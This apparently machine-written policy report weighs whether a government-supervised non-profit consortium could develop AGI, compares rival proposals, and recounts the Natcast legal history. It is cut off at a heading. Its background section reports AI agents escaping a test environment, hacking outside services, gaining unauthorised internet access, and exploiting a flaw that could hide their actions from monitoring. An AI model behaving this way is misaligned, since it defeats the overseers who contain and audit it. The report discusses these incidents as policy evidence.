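# An independent non-profit consortium under government supervision as a legal form for developing AGI

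## What is proposed and what it would have to do

One proposal for who should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an independent non-profit consortium under government supervision. Several organisations, such as AI companies and universities, would jointly found a body and pool money and staff in it. The body would run its own research and pay no profit to its founders. A government would inspect the work and could forbid parts of it, but would not manage it from day to day. Among the rival proposals, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) suggests giving the task to a single institution for the whole world, and Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favours an international project. Others would give the task to regulated private companies or to the state.

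AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work, but definitions differ and people disagree about whether it already exists. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he thought "we're there". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Benchmarks have not settled the question either. On ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent has to work out the goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserves its reasoning between requests. This uncertainty is a practical problem for anyone drafting a charter, the founding document that fixes a body's purpose, powers and governance. The founders would have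 to include a test for AGI or name the person who decides, because if the stated purpose were only "to develop AGI", some members could declare the work finished while others thought it had hardly begun.

### Who builds frontier AI in late 2026

Frontier developers, the organisations that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are currently commercial companies, in the United States chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They have only recently reached their present scale. Anthropic, founded in 2021, listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised more than $107 billion, including a private placement, at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, and The American Conservative's *Anthropic Completes Biggest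 IPO in History* (2026) gives $33 billion for the first three quarters. OpenAI has not yet listed. It told investors in the autumn that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, but that figure comes from an unnamed Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 reopened the question of whether companies like it should develop AGI. In July its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and four other services. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It conceded in its technical report on the incident that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and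 OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until 1 October. By late September it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Meanwhile, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

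OpenAI says it chose for itself when to stop and when to start again. Its statement on superintelligence says that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that the company makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It wants common standards among companies that continue to compete, because it regards competition as a protection against concentrated power. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders instead proposed in August that the United States consider nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if the market finds them unviable, in a Guardian article that InternetUA summarised in *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026). By October, Ackerman (2026) was calling for nationalisation without waiting for a failure, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Adam Thierer had argued the opposite in June, before the first incident,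 in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

A supervised non-profit falls between these positions. It has no shareholders to lose money when it pauses, and it keeps government officials out of managing the laboratory. But having no shareholders may not help much. If the consortium paused while other companies kept training, it would lose ground to them, as OpenAI feared for itself, and its staff and funders would notice.

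### Consortium and non-profit

A consortium is a group of organisations that pool money, staff or assets for a shared programme. It need not be a legal entity, since the partners can work under a contract and keep separate accounts. But a contract cannot employ researchers, own a data centre or hold a licence, so this proposal needs a legal entity.

A non-profit may earn a surplus but may not distribute it to owners or members. This rule does not make the organisation independent. Independence here means the power to choose leaders, staff and research without government instruction, within the limits of the charter. It depends on who appoints the board and who funds the organisation, so a non-profit with one large funder may have very little independence.

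The rule does not make an organization safe either. It helps by weakening one motive for haste, but scientists also race to make discoveries first, and governments race to gain an advantage. If a non-profit had run the same agents in the same badly configured environment as OpenAI did in September, the agents would still have escaped.

A non-profit can also serve a private group. Trade associations, for example, are non-profits that exist to help their members' businesses. A research consortium could obey the ban on distributing profit and still give its member companies a new model six months before anyone else, which might be worth more to them than any dividend. Charity law does restrict such favours.

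### "Supervised like a company"

Advocates sometimes say that a government should supervise the consortium as it would a company. This can mean at least three things, which lead to quite different institutions.

Government supervision may mean only that the body obeys the same tax, employment, competition, liability and criminal laws as any firm. The authorities enforce these laws mostly after something has gone wrong. The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by President Trump and executives of six companies, left American developers in roughly this position. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to receive the findings. But the accord imposes no penalties, designates no agency to supervise compliance and sets up no certification, as Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains.

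On a stricter reading, the government would supervise the consortium as it supervises banks. A bank needs a licence before it accepts deposits. Examiners inspect it regularly, and the supervisor can restrict its business, remove its managers or close it, without owning shares in it or choosing its borrowers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also looked to finance in July 2026, when he called for an American body to test the most powerful systems before their release. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers and investment firms, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. FINRA is private, but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies plan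 to launch their version without government oversight, which is the part of the arrangement that matters most here.

The phrase can also describe how a subsidiary answers to its parent, or a grantee to its funder. A funder sets conditions, asks for reports and can decline to renew the grant. It may not need a licensing statute to do this, and its conditions can cover matters a bank examiner would leave alone, such as which research to pursue and whom to hire.

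Under the proposal, the government would supervise the consortium much as it supervises banks, with the power to inspect, approve, forbid or penalise. Under general law alone, it would act only after an accident. If public money pays for part of the work, the government will also oversee the consortium as a funder. That oversight is a greater threat to the consortium's independence than supervision is, because it has no natural limit.

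Supervision differs from both ownership and control. An owner has a claim on the profits and on whatever remains if the organisation is sold. Whoever controls an organisation picks its board and, through it, decides the leaders, budget and research. An investor can own part of a company without controlling it. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies together put $26 billion into Anthropic's private placement. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that buys them less than 2% of the company, which does not let them direct it. A non-profit without shares has no such owner, but somebody still controls it. A supervisor in the strict sense neither owns nor controls the organisation. It can stop a training run but cannot order one. In practice, this distinction weakens as the number of required approvals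 grows. A department that must agree to every appointment, budget line and experiment controls the organisation, even if the statute calls this supervision.

### The example consortium

Legal tests and calculations need a specific organization to apply to, so this report uses an invented one, called the example consortium. Its numbers are round to make the arithmetic easy.

The example consortium is a Delaware non-stock corporation, which has members instead of shareholders. Delaware allows such corporations to share profits with their members, so the consortium's charter has to forbid this expressly. The members are four frontier developers and three universities. A board of nine governs the consortium, and one federal department supervises it. The budget is $20 billion a year, half from public funds and half from the members.

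The founders would still have to decide who appoints the directors. If each member names one, the four developers hold four of the nine seats and need only one university's vote for a majority. Companies competing commercially would then largely control a body that was meant to stand apart from that competition. If the government instead names five directors, it controls the body rather than supervising it. The founders must also decide whether the supervising department itself pays out the public half of the budget. If it does, the official who examines the laboratory can also threaten its income.

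### Six tests of workability

The form is workable if a body like the example consortium can pass six tests.

1. It can be created lawfully. Companies and universities can register a Delaware corporation within days. The difficulty begins when a federal agency helps to found it, because the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 bars an agency from creating or acquiring a corporation to act as an agency unless a statute specifically authorises it. The Commerce Department turned that argument in 2025 against Natcast, the non-profit that was to run a national centre for chip research.

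2. Decisions can be divided with a supervisor. Both sides must know beforehand which steps need approval. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board of technical experts to which Congress would give legal authority to approve or disapprove key decisions, in particular the training of new models and the expansion of a system's permissions. OpenAI suggests capability thresholds, measured partly by perplexity (how well a model predicts text), with proof of adequate safeguards before anyone goes past one. Either scheme needs a supervisor who can judge the evidence. People in the industry doubt that the existing federal evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has the expertise or the money, as ETV Bharat reported in *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

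3. Independence survives a change of government. The supervising department will serve presidents with opposite views of the technology, and sometimes one president with two. In mid-September 2026 Trump was dismissing warnings about AI as "hoaxes". Two weeks later he signed the accord, which, as Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* notes, allows that its steps might one day become law. In November the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wanted Congress to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence outright, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The body has to keep its leaders and its research programme under either kind of government, while still obeying a lawful order to stop.

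4. Rivals will join. The example needs four frontier developers, and only three are working together even on a standards body, a far smaller commitment than joint research. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, calls the cooperation of the large American laboratories a "cartel", and a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Membership would also be expensive. If the universities contribute knowledge and the four companies carry the members' half of the budget, each company owes $2.5 billion a year. Anthropic's adjusted operating income for the first half of 2026 was $1.6 billion, and six months of dues would have taken $1.25 billion of it.

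5. Money and staff suffice. Twenty billion dollars a year is a large sum for a research institute and a modest one for a frontier developer. Subtracting Anthropic's adjusted operating income from its revenue gives costs of about $14.7 billion for half a year, or some $29 billion at an annual rate. Part of that pays for serving customers, which a research body could largely avoid, so the comparison flatters the company's research effort. Staff may prove harder to find than money. Anthropic's listing is expected to make paper millionaires of thousands of people, and a body that issues no shares has nothing similar to offer them.

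6. The purpose holds once the technology is valuable. OpenAI itself began as a non-profit, and it is now preparing to sell shares to the public. In its early years the example consortium would own little that anyone wanted to buy. If it succeeded, it might hold something comparable to Anthropic, whose $1.5 trillion valuation equals 75 years of the consortium's budget. The members would then have every reason to look for a way of selling it, and unless the charter demands more than a simple majority, five directors could approve the sale.

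## Choosing between a consortium, private companies and a state project

A founder who expected to pass all six tests would still need a reason to prefer a consortium to the alternatives. Governments could run a joint project under a treaty, companies could continue under stricter rules, a state could take over the companies, or states could agree that nobody should build the most powerful systems. Each alternative has serious advocates, and some proposals for joint projects that seem to support a non-profit consortium actually describe something quite different.

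### Joint projects

Yoshua Bengio's *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) contains the proposal closest to a supervised non-profit consortium. Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, worries about "rogue AIs", which pursue harmful goals whether or not anyone intended them to. He expects regulation to reduce this danger but not remove it, because some countries will have weak rules and some developers will ignore strict ones. He therefore wants several democracies to set up independent non-profit laboratories, funded mostly with public money, to build AI systems that can defend people against rogue AIs.

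He wants the laboratories to be non-profit because investors would press a company to expand its market share. The company would keep its discoveries from other laboratories and favour systems that act on their own, which are more dangerous but sell better. He wants the laboratories outside government because a government might use their work against foreign economies or its opponents at home. The participating democracies would negotiate the funding together so that they could agree to rule out such uses. An umbrella organisation would set safety standards and perhaps pool computing power.

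The stated mission of Bengio's laboratories is defence, which is narrower than developing AGI. But he wants their defensive systems to be more intelligent than rogue AIs, which he assumes somebody will have built with the latest published methods. The laboratories would therefore have to work at the frontier, and largely in secret. Two years later, in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) argued more broadly for managing the most powerful AI as a global public good.

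Hausenloy and colleagues propose that states create a single laboratory, MAGIC, by treaty and order cloud providers to stop any outside training run above a fixed amount of computing. Researchers at MAGIC would begin with systems about as capable as existing ones and try to prove them safe before building anything stronger. If the proof failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The ban would keep others from overtaking them in the meantime, and *Taking control* (2023) pairs MAGIC with a global cap on computing power for the same reason. MAGIC's scientists would work in separate compartments on machines cut off from the internet, face prison for leaking secrets and accept a ban on similar work after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues leave open how states would come to agree to any of this.

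Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts with a smaller group made up of the United States, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies. They would share the cost of the largest computing clusters and use them for the largest training runs. Belfield ranks this partnership against a private project and a single-nation project on seven properties, with 1 as the best rank.

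| Property | Private | National | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: people accept it as fair and it shares the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe: rigorous testing comes before deployment | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial: no harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful: low risk of conflict between states | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse by the developer | 2 | 3 | 1 |
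| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The partnership ranks first on five of the seven properties and last on feasibility. Its high ranks elsewhere cannot make up for that, because the project has to start before it can protect anyone. The ranks are Belfield's own judgements, on questions where he finds no consensus among specialists. He leaves out universities, start-ups and open-source groups because they could not pay for frontier training. The example consortium could pay for it only as long as its four developers and the government kept funding it.

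Belfield's plan has five phases. The governments agree on a pilot and promise to buy the next generation of chips, since other customers will already have ordered the current one. The pilot then trains one frontier model, with strict testing throughout. If this goes well, the partners build a bigger cluster, and they decide again at each generation, every one to two years. In the fourth phase, the remaining private projects join. Belfield would not ban them from training, but chip makers would sell the newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership. Finally, the partnership would let rivals such as China verify enough of its work to feel less threatened. The US government would make most decisions and consult the other governments, whose main protection is that they could leave. He models the partnership on the F-35 fighter programme, which he admits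 is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

Forethought would give the allies votes as well as consulting them, in a structure modelled on Intelsat, an intergovernmental satellite organisation. Members would buy equity and earn returns on it. The United States would hold 52%, and eight other founding countries would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agree to stop training frontier models. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages, with voting rights only for buyers that are countries. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone.

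Major decisions, such as deploying a system or releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members. If all the equity carried votes, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points, almost exactly the combined share of the eight other founders. It would also need five of those eight to agree. All the other shareholders together hold only 48%, so they could not pass anything without the United States. In case the United States seized the project, all the founders would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres, and each would hold part of the encrypted weights. Forethought presents the plan as unfinished and expects to be wrong about many details.

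### Private companies under regulation

Defenders of private development think the state can control AI without building it. In *Who should own AI?*, Khanna (2026) wants the state to act as a referee and to provide sandboxes, which are controlled settings where developers can test new tools. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute says that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control, always for similar reasons, including safety, security and jobs.

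Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) defends the voluntary White House accord by arguing that agencies write rules far more slowly than the technology changes. It proposes a second accord, under which each developer would use at least 75% of its computing power to serve users. By one estimate, the present share is below 40%. The share left for developing new models would therefore fall from more than 60% to at most 25%, which would slow the race without a new agency. But the companies would have to keep a costly promise voluntarily, and the income from serving more users could pay for more computers.

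Another group accepts private companies but wants a licensing law. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* bases its case on limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The state grants this privilege on the understanding that somebody can compensate the victims if things go wrong. Nobody can compensate for an existential disaster, so the article argues that the authorities need the power to test systems and halt them before one happens. It also reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade. About 80% of that is non-cancellable, so the company would owe some $414 billion whether it trained new models or paused. A non-profit that signed the same contracts would face the same financial pressure.

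*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares to people and governments worldwide. The host government can block a product or halt development until the company meets safety standards, but it promises not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders out. Bostrom expects existing property law to hold up better than a new institution would. Foreign elites who own shares would have less reason to race or sabotage the project, and American shareholders among the elite would resist its seizure. The model also needs no treaty to begin. Bostrom thought in 2025 that the existing industry already roughly resembled it, and Anthropic's listing has since made the two more alike.

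The shares come in classes with equal claims on profit but very different voting power. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares, while Class C shares might go to founders and other key parties. If there are 99 Class A shares and one Class C share, the Class A holders receive 99% of the profit, but the Class C holder casts 1,000 of the 1,099 votes, or 91%. Bostrom would like both profit and votes to be spread widely, but the share classes make it easy to spread the profit without spreading the votes.

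### State ownership

Ackerman considers AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not own while other people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depend on it. He attacks Anthropic for suggesting, in his account, that regulators should block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. On this view, the seller should not propose how many casualties are acceptable. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", although he thought this unlikely. In Italy, the Five Star Movement called in September for a state-run AI to free public institutions from the influence of large technology companies.

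American politicians have mostly discussed partial ownership. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time tax of 50%, payable in stock, on certain companies. A public fund would hold and vote the shares, take board seats and pay dividends to citizens (Daily Maverick, *Crossed Wires*, 2026). Trump has also shown interest in government stakes, and his administration already owns 10% of the chipmaker Intel (Dolan, *Automatic for the people?*). Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation has already begun through such stakes, along with subsidies, procurement and the allocation of computing power. Kalash sees merit in small non-voting stakes that would pay into a public fund. These would give citizens some of the money but leave the decisions with the companies, which would not satisfy Ackerman.

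Belfield thought full nationalisation very unlikely because the government would have to either pay trillions of dollars at market prices or expropriate the owners and fight them in court. Sanders's tax avoids the purchase price but not the lawsuits. Belfield also wrote that the American government had shown little interest in such ventures for decades. That remark is now dated because the government has taken a stake in Intel, but a minority holding in a chipmaker is little evidence that officials could run an AI laboratory.

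Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, suspects that AI companies want the state to intervene to relieve them of copyright lawsuits and stabilise their finances. If he is right, nationalisation could rescue their shareholders. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) reports Karp's suspicion and also points out that a state can keep its data and systems under national control by working with private firms, without owning them.

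A government that owns shares in a company it also regulates has a conflict of interest. This conflict, which Daily Maverick mentions in passing, should interest the consortium's founders most. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Sanders's fund would own $750 billion of Anthropic, and the government would be promising citizens dividends from it. If the government ordered Anthropic to stop training and the share price fell by a tenth, the fund would lose $75 billion. The supervisor of a non-profit consortium would hold no shares in it, so it would not lose money by giving such an order.

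### Prohibition

Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC proposal, called in June 2026 for an international ban on superintelligence, by which he means fully autonomous systems vastly more capable than people. His article in the magazine Persuasion does not propose a joint laboratory. He argues that nobody knows how to control such a system and that research on control is falling further behind. Even if one laboratory found a solution, he says, another could go ahead without it. If he is right, the developer's legal form hardly matters, because a non-profit could not control the system either.

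Miotti thinks governments could enforce a ban. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines for making them. Satellites can see the data centres. Countries that agreed to the ban could use export controls, sanctions and intelligence against anyone who broke it. Townhall, which does not want a halt, cites a September poll in which a majority, Trump voters included, favoured stopping the development of superintelligence immediately. According to Common Dreams, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act.

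Miotti's comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks because his treaty would have to prevent development, not just use. He notes that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945, but several countries have built them since then. He also expects better algorithms and smaller hardware to defeat monitoring, possibly within a few years. A ban would then only buy time, and Bengio's argument for defensive research would still apply to whatever people built in breach of the ban.

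A ban on superintelligence would not necessarily rule out AGI. The consortium could in principle develop AI up to the banned level of capability. Its charter would then need to set that limit as well as a goal, and someone would have to recognise the limit before the researchers passed it.

### Which proposals are non-profit, independent and supervised

The table applies the definitions from the first section.

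| Proposal | Non-profit? | Independent of governments? | Supervised by a government? | Sole developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio's laboratories | Yes | Yes, with mostly public money | Partly: an umbrella body sets standards | No |
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Doubtful: member states share the gains | No: states create and support it | No separate supervisor | Yes, worldwide |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | No: companies may profit | No: the US government leads | The main decision-maker also oversees it | Possibly, in the end |
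| International project (Forethought) | No: sells equity | No: countries vote, the US with 52% | The member governments oversee themselves | Yes, among members |
| Open global investment (Bostrom) | No: sells equity | Largely, with promises against seizure | Yes | Either way |
| Sanders's public fund | No: pays dividends | No: public directors and votes | The regulator is also an owner | No |
| Example consortium | Yes | Depends on who appoints the board | Yes | No |

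None of the other proposals meets all three conditions. The laboratories Bengio proposes come closest, but he does not say whether the umbrella organisation could inspect them or stop their work. The company Bostrom proposes has the clearest separation between developer and supervisor, but it is for-profit. Founders who cite MAGIC or Forethought's project in support of a non-profit consortium are therefore using arguments made for a different arrangement, usually a monopoly.

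### One project or several

The case for a single project depends on the value of being able to pause. As Bostrom explains it, the leading developer may need to stop at a critical level of capability while its safety team builds and tests more safeguards. If a competitor is close behind, stopping means giving up the lead, perhaps to someone less careful. Forethought thinks even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable.

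A consortium could let its members pause for longer without losing their lead, but how much longer depends much more on which company stays outside than on how many join. Suppose that five companies develop frontier AI, and that the leader is three months ahead of the second and nine months ahead of the fifth. The leader can pause for three months and still be first. If the first four merge their frontier work in a consortium, it can pause for nine months. But if the second company stays out and the other four merge, the limit is still three months, unless pooling their resources makes them faster.

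It also depends on whether the members stop their own frontier training, which the example consortium's design does not so far require. If they continued, they would together be paying $10 billion a year to create another competitor, and the United States would have six frontier developers instead of five.

A joint project can still have rivals. Bostrom points out that an international laboratory would have a real monopoly only under a binding agreement among all capable countries. He adds that a government could similarly favour an ordinary company by licensing only that company. Granting a monopoly is therefore a separate legal decision from choosing a non-profit.

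A Western monopoly could also turn a race between companies into a race between states. Forethought lists this as a drawback of its plan, since China is less likely to join such a project than one led by the United Nations. Belfield replies that China would have less to fear from several allies than from the United States alone, because one leader could hardly persuade all the partners to launch a surprise attack in secret. But he would keep China out of the laboratory and limit its access to advanced chips, and China might well respond with a bigger programme of its own.

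Enforcing a monopoly becomes harder with time. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested banning training runs outside the monopoly that exceed 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. This limit was already below the frontier, as Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, which was on sale in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 20 times as much. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that the limit would have to fall further as better algorithms achieved the same results with less computing, and each reduction would bring more ordinary computer users under the ban.

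Bengio favors having several laboratories because, if one of them produced a rogue AI, the others would have systems of comparable ability to resist it. If democracy collapsed in one country, the remaining countries would preserve the balance of power. He also thinks that groups with different ideas make faster progress when they share results. A sole developer with AGI would have no equal to restrain it, and a secret one might also escape political control. Bostrom notes that during the Manhattan Project, only a handful of leaders in Congress knew that the atomic bomb was being developed, and even Vice President Truman did not know.

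More laboratories also mean more chances of an accident. If each laboratory independently had a 2% chance a year of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance of at least one failure among five would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6% a year. Bengio could answer that if one of the five failed, the other four could help defend against its system, whereas a sole laboratory would have no such backup. That is persuasive if defenders can contain an attacker of about equal ability. But if a single escaped system could do irreversible harm before anyone reacted, as might happen with an engineered virus, the number of accidents matters more and fewer laboratories would be safer. Nobody knows which is true for AGI, and much of the dispute depends on it.

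Belfield also answers fears of a monopoly by arguing that rising costs have already left only a few companies at the frontier, so his partnership would reduce the number of projects only from perhaps four to perhaps one. That reduction, though numerically small, would remove the last competitors who could expose or resist the leader.

The two sides have similar proposals. Hausenloy and his co-authors admit that centralising research could slow it down, and they would consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. This is much like Bengio's network, plus a ban on advanced AI development outside it. The example consortium could copy part of this design by keeping two research teams under separate leaders, without access to each other's models. This would add some variety and a check on mistakes, but one board would still control both teams.

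### Power, competence and legitimacy

Bostrom's model would create what he calls a dual veto, in which the company and the government each have substantial power. The consortium would have much the same arrangement without the profits. But Bostrom counts shareholders as a protection, because wealthy and influential people would fight to save their investment if a government tried to seize the company. Nobody would have an investment to lose in a non-profit, and its member companies might even welcome a takeover if it ended their dues. The consortium is therefore less protected against seizure than a listed company, and its founders would have to find other people willing to defend it.

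Existing companies are more competent at developing AI, and the designers of joint projects tacitly admit this by relying on them. Forethought would contract the development out to one or more of them, and Belfield would make them partners. Forethought lists bureaucracy and bad decisions among its main hesitations about its own plan. Bostrom compares AGI development to a military campaign, in which commanders must respond to events faster than anyone can write regulations. A board that includes four competitors and three universities, and needs a department's approval for major steps, is unlikely to respond that quickly.

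A state project would probably be the most secure of the three. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a developer can probably stop criminal groups and disloyal insiders. Protection against foreign states would require intrusive vetting, a ban on personal devices and work in windowless rooms. Governments can impose such conditions, but many researchers would refuse them. University researchers have particular reason to refuse, because they expect to publish and work with foreign colleagues.

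Legitimacy depends on whose consent counts. Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to nearly 1 (one person has everything), to compare how evenly the options would spread ownership of AGI across the world. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, owned all of it in equal shares, the coefficient would be 1 minus 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide stock ownership, so a listed company would spread the gains slightly more evenly than an American state project.

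The comparison is limited because it assumes that influence follows money, which would not be true in a company with Class C shares. It also cannot rank a non-profit, which distributes no gains. The consortium's problem is that nobody elected its nine directors. Supervision by a democratic government provides some consent, but only from one country. Forethought admits that the group of founders it proposes is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as possibly the only feasible arrangement.

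### What would decide a founder

The consortium makes most sense if commercial pressure is the main reason developers take risks. OpenAI's complaint that its September pause hurt it competitively supports this explanation, though the pause resulted from a configuration error, which isn't evidence of commercial pressure. A founder could learn more from the companies' internal records. Removing shareholders would address the cause if managers had repeatedly overruled safety staff to meet a release date, but would do little if most incidents came from unforeseen mistakes.

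The founder would also need the nearest competitors to join, under a charter that obliges them to stop their own frontier training. If the closest competitor refused, a licensing law that applied to every developer would slow the race more than a consortium without that competitor, and it would save the founder $20 billion a year.

In other circumstances, a founder should not choose a consortium at all. If the closest rival were a foreign state programme, an American non-profit could not recruit or bind it, and the founder should prefer Belfield's partnership or a treaty. If researchers still had no way of controlling systems far more capable than people, and no prospect of one, the founder should support Miotti's ban instead. The founder should also reject the consortium if the government insisted on appointing most of the board, because citizens could hold a state project to account more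 easily if the government openly owned it.

The consortium may take too long to set up, whatever its merits. Belfield expected institutions like the one he proposed to take years or decades to build, whereas Bostrom chose the ordinary company partly because it already exists. Registering the consortium would be quick, but its founders would then have to recruit rival companies, obtain public money and equip a laboratory. If that took three years and AGI took two, one of the consortium's members or a competitor would have built AGI before the consortium opened.

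## Creating the body lawfully in the United States

Companies and universities that found a consortium on their own need little more than a filing in Delaware. But nearly all the joint projects described above involve a government from the beginning, often because it chooses and pays the founders. A US federal department that did this without specific authorisation by statute could break the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 (the Control Act). Congress passed it after finding that agencies were setting up corporations under state law to do government business outside congressional oversight.

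In 2025 the Commerce Department used the Control Act to end Natcast, a non-profit that resembled the example consortium in several ways. Its members were technology companies and universities, the federal government funded it, and the Commerce officials who planned it under the previous president wanted it to be independent.

### How the Commerce Department founded Natcast

In the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip research and manufacturing, Congress told the Secretary of Commerce to establish a National Semiconductor Technology Center that would operate as a "public private-sector consortium", but it did not decide who should run the centre. In April 2023 the Commerce Department announced that a new non-profit would do so. *‘Semiconductor slush fund’* (Mui, 2025) quotes Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, as saying that the operator had to be "viewed as independent, neutral,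 trusted and science-driven".

The department invited the public to nominate members of a selection committee, then appointed five private citizens to it. The committee picked the trustees, who were supposed to incorporate the non-profit so that the department did not do so itself. Officially, both groups acted independently of the department. But in September 2023 the department gave the trustees a 249-page guidebook, parts of which it had paid outside lawyers to write.

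The details come from the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025), an opinion by the Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch. The guidebook contained a ready-to-file certificate of incorporation, model bylaws, a sample application for tax exemption and more than a dozen internal policies. Officials described all of these documents as recommendations and told the trustees that the department could not pay any start-up costs until the corporation existed.

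The trustees incorporated it in Delaware on 19 October 2023 as SemiUS, one of three names the department had recommended, and later renamed it Natcast. Their bylaws closely followed the model. One trustee who signed the founding documents had earlier helped choose the selection committee, and apparently worked on the guidebook, as senior counsellor to the Secretary of Commerce.

In February 2024 Natcast and four federal agencies signed the Department of Commerce's *Consortium Agreement to Establish the National Semiconductor Technology Center*. It gave the centre a steering committee on which Commerce had three votes and the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation had one each. A private-sector member would get a seventh vote, subject to the Commerce Secretary's approval. Natcast's chief executive could attend but not vote. The committee had to approve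 the centre's strategic plan every year, and if it missed the deadline the secretary could approve the plan alone.

Most of the money came late, in January 2025, when the Department of Commerce announced up to $6.3 billion over ten years for running the centre, in addition to $1.1 billion for work on chip packaging, for a total of up to $7.4 billion. The two sides signed on 16 January, four days before President Trump took office.

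Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, objected to both the timing and the terms. The agreement required the department to pay Natcast in advance, every year and whenever Natcast reached certain milestones. It also didn't let the department terminate for convenience, which the government can normally do. In his letter to Natcast's chief executive on 25 August 2025, Lutnick (2025) wrote that these terms were an attempt to bind future administrations. He declared the agreement void from the start on the ground that the department had created Natcast illegally. By then, according to the Office of Legal Counsel, Natcast had drawn $50 million of the $7.4 billion.

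Natcast laid off its employees and ceased operations in September 2025, according to *Semiconductors* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO estimated that the change of approach had led to the loss of at least two years of planning time. It also counted $64.1 million in closeout costs, such as leases.

In April 2026 NIST, the department's standards institute, published a charter under which the department will run the centre itself (NIST 2026). The charter names the three other agencies as members, but officials told GAO in May that they had not yet engaged with any of the three. GAO found no detailed plan for meeting the requirements of the CHIPS Act, and the department agreed to write one. Companies that join the centre will have little to rely on, because the charter lets one official change the terms at any time and gives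 nobody any legal rights.

### Why the Justice Department found it unlawful

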